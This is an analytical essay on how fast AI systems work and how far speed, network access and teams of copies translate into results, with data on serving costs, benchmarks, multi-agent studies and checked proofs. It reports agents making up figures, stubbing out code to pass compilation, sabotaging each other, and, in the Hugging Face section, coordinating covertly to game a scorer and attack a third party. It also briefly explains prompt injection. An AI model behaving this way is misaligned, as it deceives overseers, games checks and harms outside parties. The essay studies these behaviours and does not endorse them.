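Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and, when there is no danger, gives a false alarm in one reading out of ten. If a controller waits for three warnings in a row before acting, and the errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to one in a thousand. But the controller then responds two seconds later than if it had acted on the first warning, and a faster processor would not shorten that delay because the readings would still arrive once a second.

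Leaders in Delhi or Islamabad could therefore meet a five-minute deadline by retaliating at the first radar signal, but they might start a war over a false alarm. In less deadly settings, competition also encourages people to act before they check. Sandberg recalls that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about a war from 40 years earlier, because traders who stopped to check would have been too slow.

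The need for information also slows AI systems, which sometimes gives people more time. If an agent needs a week of sales figures before it can choose a supplier, its owner has a week to question the plan. There is no such delay when an action requires no new information, such as deleting a database that the agent already has permission to delete.

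## How fast AI systems work today, and how well

How well any of these arguments fits present-day AI depends on how fast the systems work, and their measured speed depends on whether the time they spend reasoning before an answer is counted. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the highest-scoring language models, wrote about 70 words a second, according to the *LLM Leaderboard* compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. But at its most thorough setting, it reasoned for more than ten minutes before starting its answer.

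### Why a faster reply costs more

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, but it can process a long prompt largely in parallel because the whole text is already there. In the tests in Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, the wait for the first token still grew with the length of the prompt, even with reasoning switched off. For two GPT-5.6 models, each extra block of text added more delay than the one before, while for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the added delay stayed nearly constant.

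During writing, fetching the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so operators serve many customers at once. After a chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to a hundred customers' next tokens almost as quickly as to one. But it must also fetch a separate record for each customer, which holds the model's intermediate results for that customer's text so far. If the weights fill *W* bytes, each record fills *K* bytes and the memory delivers *R* bytes a second, then writing one token for each of *B* customers takes roughly

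time per token = (*W* + *B* × *K*) / *R*.

Suppose the weights fill 400 gigabytes, each record fills 2 gigabytes, and a group of chips together reads 40,000 gigabytes a second:

| Customers at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 15 ms | 67 | 6,700 |
| 500 | 35 ms | 29 | 14,300 |

The chips cost about the same to run in all three cases. With 500 customers, each token costs less than a hundredth as much as with one customer, but each customer waits three and a half times as long for each token. Real systems are also limited by arithmetic, which eventually becomes the bottleneck, and by the need for chips to exchange results.

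The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, report 163 tokens a second for a single request to a large Qwen model. With 256 requests in progress, their system finished 7.33 requests a second, so each request took about 35 seconds on average.

### Speeds in late 2026

Most leading models write at 50 to 100 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second, over 100 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute. These speeds leave out the time between the user sending a question and the model starting its answer, and including it changes the comparison. The table uses Artificial Analysis's measurements from early November 2026 for an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons, and the score combines results from several tests of ability.

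| Model | Score | Tokens per second while writing | Seconds until the answer is complete | Words per minute, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 89 | 158 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 | 94 | 633 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 58 | 91 | 23 | 969 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 67 | 356 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 50 | 13 | 1,800 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (no reasoning) | 19 | 172 | 4 | 5,400 |
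| Celeris-1 | not ranked | 1,581 | 0.9 | 25,000 |

By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 at its most thorough setting is slower than the typist. The comparison is a little unfair, because the typist is only copying, while a person answering a hard question would also have to think before typing.

AI models generate text much faster on specialised chips. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the chipmaker Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis verified the speed, which was 6.7 times that of the next-fastest cloud service and 23 times the median. Cerebras builds memory into its very large chips, so the weights travel a shorter distance.

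The Canadian company Taalas has designed a chip around one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, describes it as so fast that a video of it would look like a screenshot. At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip produces a token every 59 microseconds, which brings it much closer than ordinary systems to the purpose-built circuit that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But the model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion weights, which Taalas compressed to three or six bits each. Taalas also has to make new chips for each new model.

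Software can also let a model generate more than one token at a time. Mercury 2.5 is a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and improves the whole draft over several rounds. It reached 1,178 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's tests. Neither Mercury 2.5 nor Celeris-1 has a score on the leaderboard, so their speeds are weak evidence of how fast the most capable models could run.

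Customers can pay for faster output from the same model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a standard speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5 and a fast mode at about 2.5 times that rate. For long prompts on the earlier Opus 4.6, fast mode is six times as expensive as the standard service, based on Willison's price figures.

### Reasoning, tools and errors

The long waits in the table come from reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer and which many companies hide from users. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* compared Astra's settings. The model wrote at about 50 tokens a second in all of them, but the wait before the answer was 3 seconds at the lowest setting, 6 at medium and 352 at the highest. The score rose only from 50 at medium to 53 at the highest. A user in a hurry therefore loses little on most questions by choosing medium,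 although the three extra points may come from the hardest ones.

These waits also vary a lot between measurements. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* lists a wait of 208 seconds at the highest setting, while the leaderboard listed 348 seconds at about the same time. It also reports that the average task in the company's tests took 19.1 minutes, compared with a median of 12.5 minutes for similarly priced models.

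Agents spend time using tools as well as writing. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated how long models take to complete office tasks such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task, while GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes and scored somewhat lower. The company calculated these times from the number of tokens each model wrote, its typical speed and the recorded time its tools took. For example, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which takes 25.5 minutes, and its tools took another 3.1 minutes.

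If Fable 5 could write at 981 tokens a second, as Kimi K2.6 does on Cerebras chips, its writing time would fall to 2.4 minutes, but the tools would still take 3.1 minutes. The task would take about five and a half minutes, so the agent would be only five times faster even though the model wrote nearly 11 times faster. Tools now account for about 12 per cent of the time on these tasks, and their share would grow as models got faster. The estimates also exclude time spent waiting for a person, which took up about 80 per cent of the Claude sessions in Anthropic's report.

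A quick answer may also be wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in only 31 per cent of its attempts at a test on professional documents. When the model did not give the right answer on a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 51 per cent of the time and otherwise declined or gave an incomplete answer. This figure, called the hallucination rate, was 92 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

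When an AI agent sometimes fails, the time to get an acceptable result includes checking its work and repeating failed attempts. If each attempt takes *a* minutes, each check takes *c* minutes, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an acceptable result takes (*a* + *c*)/*p* minutes on average. For example, if an agent finishes a job in 10 minutes, a person needs 20 minutes to check it, and half the attempts fail, an acceptable result takes an hour on average. If a person could do the job in 90 minutes, using the agent saves only a third of the time, even though it works nine times as fast. An instant and reliable automatic check would reduce the average to 20 minutes.

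### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 freelance professionals with four AI agents on 16 computer tasks, with three people assigned to each task. The tasks included checking attendance records, modelling share prices and designing a logo. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, or about seven minutes for an hour of human work. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39.

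But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it switched to reports it found on the web.

The people also did work that nobody had asked for. Two of the three who built a company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page worked only on laptops, so some of the people's extra time went into better work. The speed comparison also leaves out the tasks that agents could not do, and those may well be the ones where agents would have saved the least time.

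A quarter of the human workflows in the study involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than people who used none, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower and spent much of their time checking and correcting its output. Wang and colleagues did not assign people to these groups, and they note that the people who handed over the whole task may have been less expert to begin with.

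The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the agents' error rates are out of date. Their speeds may be too, though newer agents aren't necessarily faster, because newer models often reason for longer.

Whether people or AI agents do better can depend on how much time they have. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared agents with 61 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test ideas more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time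 because they were worse at building on what they had already learned.

Those results describe the models of 2024. Agents have since become able to make progress for days on suitable projects, so people may no longer overtake them after eight hours. The old pattern still matters because, given enough time, a slow worker that keeps improving will overtake a fast one that has stopped.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, but it might finish them in 20 minutes or in two days. Horizons have grown greatly since 2024, which means that models can do longer and harder tasks, not that they do a given task faster.

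### Half a million lines in 11 days

A large software project in May 2026 shows how these quantities combine. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents some of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

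The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other agents.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections.
3. They translated the rest of the 1,448 files in the same way.
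4. They corrected about 16,000 errors that stopped the new program from compiling, which means turning into something a computer can run.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and corrected the code until every test passed.

The third stage took about two days and the fourth about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the 11 days therefore went into making the program work rather than writing the first draft. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner says none of the code worked at that point. The finished change added about a million lines, an average of 64 a minute over the 11 days.

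The agents wrote 690 million tokens, an average of 726 a second. At the 91 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5, a single copy would have needed 88 days to write that much, and eight copies writing without a break could have done it in 11 days. Sumner ran about 64 copies at the peak, which let some write while others waited for tests, tools or one another's corrections. The computer they shared was sometimes the bottleneck, and one slow search could freeze its disk for minutes.

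The project also needed human judgement. About two minutes into the main translation, the agents began interfering with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, some agents achieved this by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He dealt with such problems mainly by changing the agents' shared instructions rather than correcting the code himself. A single change could improve the work of dozens of agents, so one person could supervise them all.

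The translated code passed every test, and Sumner's team did not delete or skip any. The tests make more than a million separate checks on some systems, but they missed 19 faults that the translation introduced, which the team has since corrected. In one case, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished program. Sumner also lists 128 older bugs that the new version fixes. Anthropic has used the new code in its product Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer.

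Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, which would mean the agents finished about 33 times faster. The agents cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner's estimate is a guess, and he works for the company that sells the model, but even if the engineers had needed only three months, the agents would have been about eight times faster.

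The job also suited agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, many agents could work on different files at once, and the tests quickly showed whether the code worked. Someone designing a new product starts with none of these advantages.

### Speed and judgement

When a machine wins a timed contest, it can be hard to tell whether it acted faster or chose better. A public dispute about this arose in January 2019, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II by ten games to none. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, so speed matters as well as strategy. DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better strategy.

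Critics answered that AlphaStar made bursts of more than 1,000 actions a minute during battles, which the average did not show. Five seconds at 1,500 actions a minute adds up to 125 actions, which hardly affect the average in a ten-minute game with 2,800 actions but can decide a battle. Professionals click very fast too, but many of their clicks only repeat an order, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's were useful and precise. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. One of the professionals later beat a version that had to use the camera, although DeepMind had trained that version for only a week.

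DeepMind then tightened the rules, limiting AlphaStar to the camera's view and to 22 different actions in any five seconds. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* in October 2019 that it still ranked above 99.8 per cent of the players on the game's official ladder. The critics were right that the first matches did not separate speed from strategy, but the later results show that AlphaStar could beat most people without superhuman clicking.

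In fast games, a language model may choose a good move too late for it to be useful. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), Hao Kang and colleagues tested language models in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated high-frequency trading. A smaller or more compressed model sometimes did better than a more accurate one because it answered sooner. The best balance of speed and accuracy differed between the two tasks, so a faster model was not always better.

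Another solution is to run a fast process and a slow one together. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Yule Wen and colleagues (2025) tested agents in games that kept moving while the models reasoned. Agents that reacted at once tended to miss longer-term consequences, and agents that planned at length acted on outdated information. Agents that combined the two, with the fast process able to use the slow one's unfinished reasoning, did better than either as the games became harder and the time shorter.

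Companies have recently started to sell models that only make quick choices. *Decision engines are the next big hype* (Goldstuck, 2026) describes Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe AI that attracted attention in September 2026. A customer sends Jev information and a list of permitted answers, such as "approve" and "decline", and it returns a probability for each answer. Jev avoids the serial part of text generation because it does not write its answer token by token. OpenAI announced a similar service, Decisions API, on 29 September, and Amazon's cloud business followed on 1 October.

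Sam Altman says that concentrating on a single choice lets OpenAI make its model "extremely fast", which is a vendor's claim rather than an independent measurement. The logic is sound, but the gain depends on what the model is compared with. An ordinary language model also needs only one step to write a one-token answer, so a decision model should save the most time where the ordinary model would have reasoned at length. The ordinary model may need that reasoning to get a difficult decision right.

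The difference in price is easier to establish. TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens for Jev, while GPT-5.6 Sol costs 4 dollars. A bank that checks a million transactions a day for fraud, using 500 tokens for each, would pay 21 dollars a day for Jev instead of 2,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price it could afford to check every transaction. But if Jev got 1 per cent of them wrong, it would make 10,000 mistakes a day. It would also have no suitable answer for a case that the bank had not foreseen when it wrote the list of permitted answers.

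## What network access and teams of copies add

However quickly a language model writes, it can't work out yesterday's exchange rate or what a customer ordered last week by reasoning alone. Network access lets it look up such facts, and also lets several agents share a job. Both uses help far more with some tasks than with others.

### Looking things up

Search helps most when the answer is already on a web page. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o trained to search the web correctly answered 90 per cent of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o without search had answered 38 per cent correctly.

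The gain is smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions meant to exclude anything a quick search would answer. A summary of the results, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 per cent without tools and 64.7 per cent with them, a difference of about 200 questions. DeepSeek reports a larger gain for its V4 Pro model, from 42.7 to 60 per cent, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

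These gains come from more than search. Claude could also run programs, which helps with calculations, and use up to three million tokens on a question. DeepSeek does not describe its tools in detail, so it is unclear whether its model used the web better or had better tools.

A model with search may also find the exam itself. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the questions, which may inflate scores. Anthropic blocked the sources it knew about and had another model read every transcript. Answers counted as wrong if that model confirmed that Claude had taken them from a page about the exam.

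### False pages, hostile text and delay

Search engines do not rank pages by accuracy. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's early research agents consistently chose content farms (sites that produce cheap articles designed to rank highly) over academic papers lower in the results. Human testers noticed the problem, and the company reduced it by adding advice about good sources to the agents' instructions.

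Agents also differ in how well they cope with a source that lies. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent used reports from four scouts to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time however often the scout lied. The accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

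A hostile web page can change what a model does as well as misinform it. A model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a web page in the same stream of tokens, so it may mistake a sentence on the page for an order. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. For example, a hotel's website could contain a hidden instruction for visiting agents to email their user's card number to a certain address. The user may lose money if the agent can send email, but if it can only read, the worst result is a bad answer.

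Searching takes time too, especially when an agent does it one page at a time. Anthropic says running three to five agents at once, each with several searches in progress, cut the time spent on complex research questions by up to 90 per cent.

### One agent or a team

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the work, divides it among several helpers and combines what they find. On the company's own test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. The team divided the companies among its members and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

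The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, so some of the team's advantage may have come from using more computing. Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have used that many tokens as effectively, because models still struggle to keep track of very long texts.

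To separate teamwork from spending, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total budget of steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in teams of up to four agents, and compared four ways of organising a team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
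- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent assigns the work, and the others can also talk among themselves.

The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate. The changes are relative, so a rise from 30 to 45 per cent would count as +50 per cent.

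| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

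Teams helped with financial analysis because the work splits naturally into separate parts. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read news about regulation and a third looked at the company's operations. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both immediately, and then used much of its budget on messages.

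Long chains of steps are especially hard for teams that split a fixed budget. If the budget is 12 steps, one agent can follow a chain of 12. Four agents with three steps each cannot finish even a chain of five unless one explains its unfinished work to another, and the explanation may leave something out. An operator with enough money could give every agent a full budget, so the study probably understates what a well-funded team can do.

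Even so, teams needed more tokens than a single agent to reach the same performance, from 1.6 times as many for independent teams to 6.2 times as many for hybrid ones. Averaged over all six tasks, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3 per cent), but that average combines the large gains and losses.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that threshold holds for newer and stronger models, they will gain less from teams on these tasks. But operators would presumably give stronger models harder work, where success rates are lower. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, and some of the tests were small. On software repair, for instance, the best team solved only about two fewer tasks out of 160 than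 one agent did.

### Larger teams

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token.

The comparison overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the team could search anywhere while the separate agents were assigned to the core code. Roughly half of the team's discoveries were outside that code, and within it the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Choosing where to look is an advantage, but a single agent could have had the same freedom. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would have reason to use both.

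Work whose parts depend on one another is harder to share. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Teams of 80 agents running two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most conflicted with other changes or never became part of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on shared files and still combined their results. All the games were bad.

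The number of possible conversations grows faster than the team. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight agents and 3,160 for 80. Having a lead agent makes most of these conversations unnecessary, but the lead has to read everyone's reports. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. On the paper's web development tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Token use does not show which team wrote the best software.

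Larger teams can succeed when they can check their work against a clear test. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux operating system. The project shows that a team can do such a job with little supervision, but it doesn't show how long one agent would have needed.

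### When each copy knows only a part

Agents that divide up a subject have to tell one another what they found, which is a weak point. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

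The agents either failed to mention what only they knew or deferred to the others once the others agreed. Human groups make the same mistakes. A faster network would not have helped, because the agents could already send one another unlimited text.

Copies of one model can also work against each other. Anthropic told three copies to translate the same program into three different languages. None knew about the others at first, and they soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and lock one another out of the computer. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or did not end at all. The copies had the same weights but did not share a goal, unlike those in Bostrom's copy clan.

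### Why 1,000 copies are worth less than 1,000 opinions

If a thousand people each guess the cost of a bridge, they will make different mistakes, and many will cancel out in the average. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging does not cancel.

Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if one copy's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if all the copies make the same error. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ² and every pair of copies has correlation *ρ*. The average of *N* estimates then has variance

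σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

With *M* independent estimates, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the copies are worth:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.2, *M* is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. If one copy's estimate for the bridge is typically off by $10 million, the average of 1,000 independent estimates would be off by about $0.3 million, and the average of the correlated copies' estimates would be off by about $4.5 million.

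| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any number of copies whose estimates have correlation *ρ* is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.2, the first ten of 1,000 copies provide most of the benefit, and the other 990 add very little.

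The 0.2 is only an example, and the real figure will vary with the model and the question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two different models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This measure shows where *ρ* is likely to be high, though it is not the *ρ* in the formula. Models shared more errors when they came from the same developer and when they were individually more accurate. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore become less useful as both models improve.

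Copies of a single model are presumably even more alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents competing for time on a shared system all tried to get ahead by asking repeatedly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same company's models. An operator can also lower the correlation by giving copies different information or mixing models. But the sameness that causes the problem also lets copies pool their learning by averaging weights, so an operator who mixes models gives up that advantage.

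### Dividing up the work

The formula applies when copies answer the same question and someone combines their answers. If 1,000 copies each translate a different document, the operator gets 1,000 translated documents no matter how correlated the copies' errors are. But if the model misunderstands a legal term, every contract that contains the term will have the same mistake, and a second copy checking the translation may not notice it.

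Repeated attempts at one problem fall somewhere in between. If the attempts are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, hundreds of them will almost certainly include a success. But a model could have a 1 per cent success rate because it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99. In that case, 500 attempts at a problem are no better than one. Real models are between these extremes, and an operator can find out where by running the same problem several times.

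### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running in a test of its models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

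Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

OpenAI and METR each published a report on 26 August. The dates below come from those reports, except the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

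| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI staff find agents in an earlier test exchanging messages, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
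| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Nobody identified the agents' owner until nine days after the attack began. By then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, but it could not tell from them which model was responsible.

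Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and wrote about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and METR traced the work of 9 out of 30 randomly picked agents back to this coordinator. The agents also agreed on words for claiming work or telling others to stop, but they still duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict.

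Some agents ran an experiment to inform the others, accepting that they would almost certainly fail at their own task. This resembles Sotala's suggestion that minds without self-interest would co-operate unusually well, although other agents sometimes pressed them hard to volunteer. METR judges that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

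The agents in this incident also shared a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for a way around the check. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and that the agents could have passed with what they already had. More than a thousand agents did not correct the error. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one research model, and they had read the same description of the test.

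The case shows that current agents can find one another, divide up work and carry out a real attack without a person organising them. It also shows that giving copies separate tasks does not isolate them if they share infrastructure. METR adds that agents at OpenAI had been improvising message boards since May, so the behaviour was not a single accident.

This case is much weaker evidence about how much the connection added. Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the co-ordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, the main model was a prototype that it did not intend to release, and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. Other models, given tasks that were possible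 to complete, might never have started looking for help.

METR's six-day investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. The investigators warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well co-ordinated the attackers were.

The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why they stopped. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and the group could not replace them.

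## Whether faster work brings faster results

Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a large gain in one step of a job to produce a smaller gain in the finished result. Dasey and Cotra accept this for much of the economy but expect AI to move quickly in fields where nearly all the work happens on computers. Researchers have measured output in several fields, which differ in how much of the work is digital and how soon workers learn whether a result is right.

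| Field | Work away from the computer | How people check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Almost none | A proof-checking program, often within minutes |
| Breaking into networks | Almost none | The attacker gets in or doesn't |
| Software | Agreeing what to build, finding users | Tests, in minutes; users, over months |
| AI research | Building data centres | Test scores, after hours or months of training |
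| Laboratory biology | Most of it | Experiments, over days or weeks |

### Proofs that a computer can check

In early 2026, checking was still the slow step in AI mathematics. OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from specialists, the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were likely correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It withdrew one it had been confident about, and specialists were still assessing several others.

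By August OpenAI was using a computer for much of the checking. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions by an early version of GPT-6 Astra to problems with no progress on the main result for at least ten years. The company also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A writer must mark any skipped step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contained no such gaps.

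OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution. Willison pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model solved one problem in 50, each solution cost about $100,000, including the failed attempts.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take more than 14 years of full-time work. Lean removes most of that work for the manuscripts with formal proofs.

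Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version of a theorem means the same as the English one. For example, a mistyped definition might describe a kind of number that doesn't exist. Lean would then accept a proof that all such numbers have some remarkable property, because no counterexample exists. Lean also can't determine which of the 722 results are worth knowing, so mathematicians have to decide that themselves.

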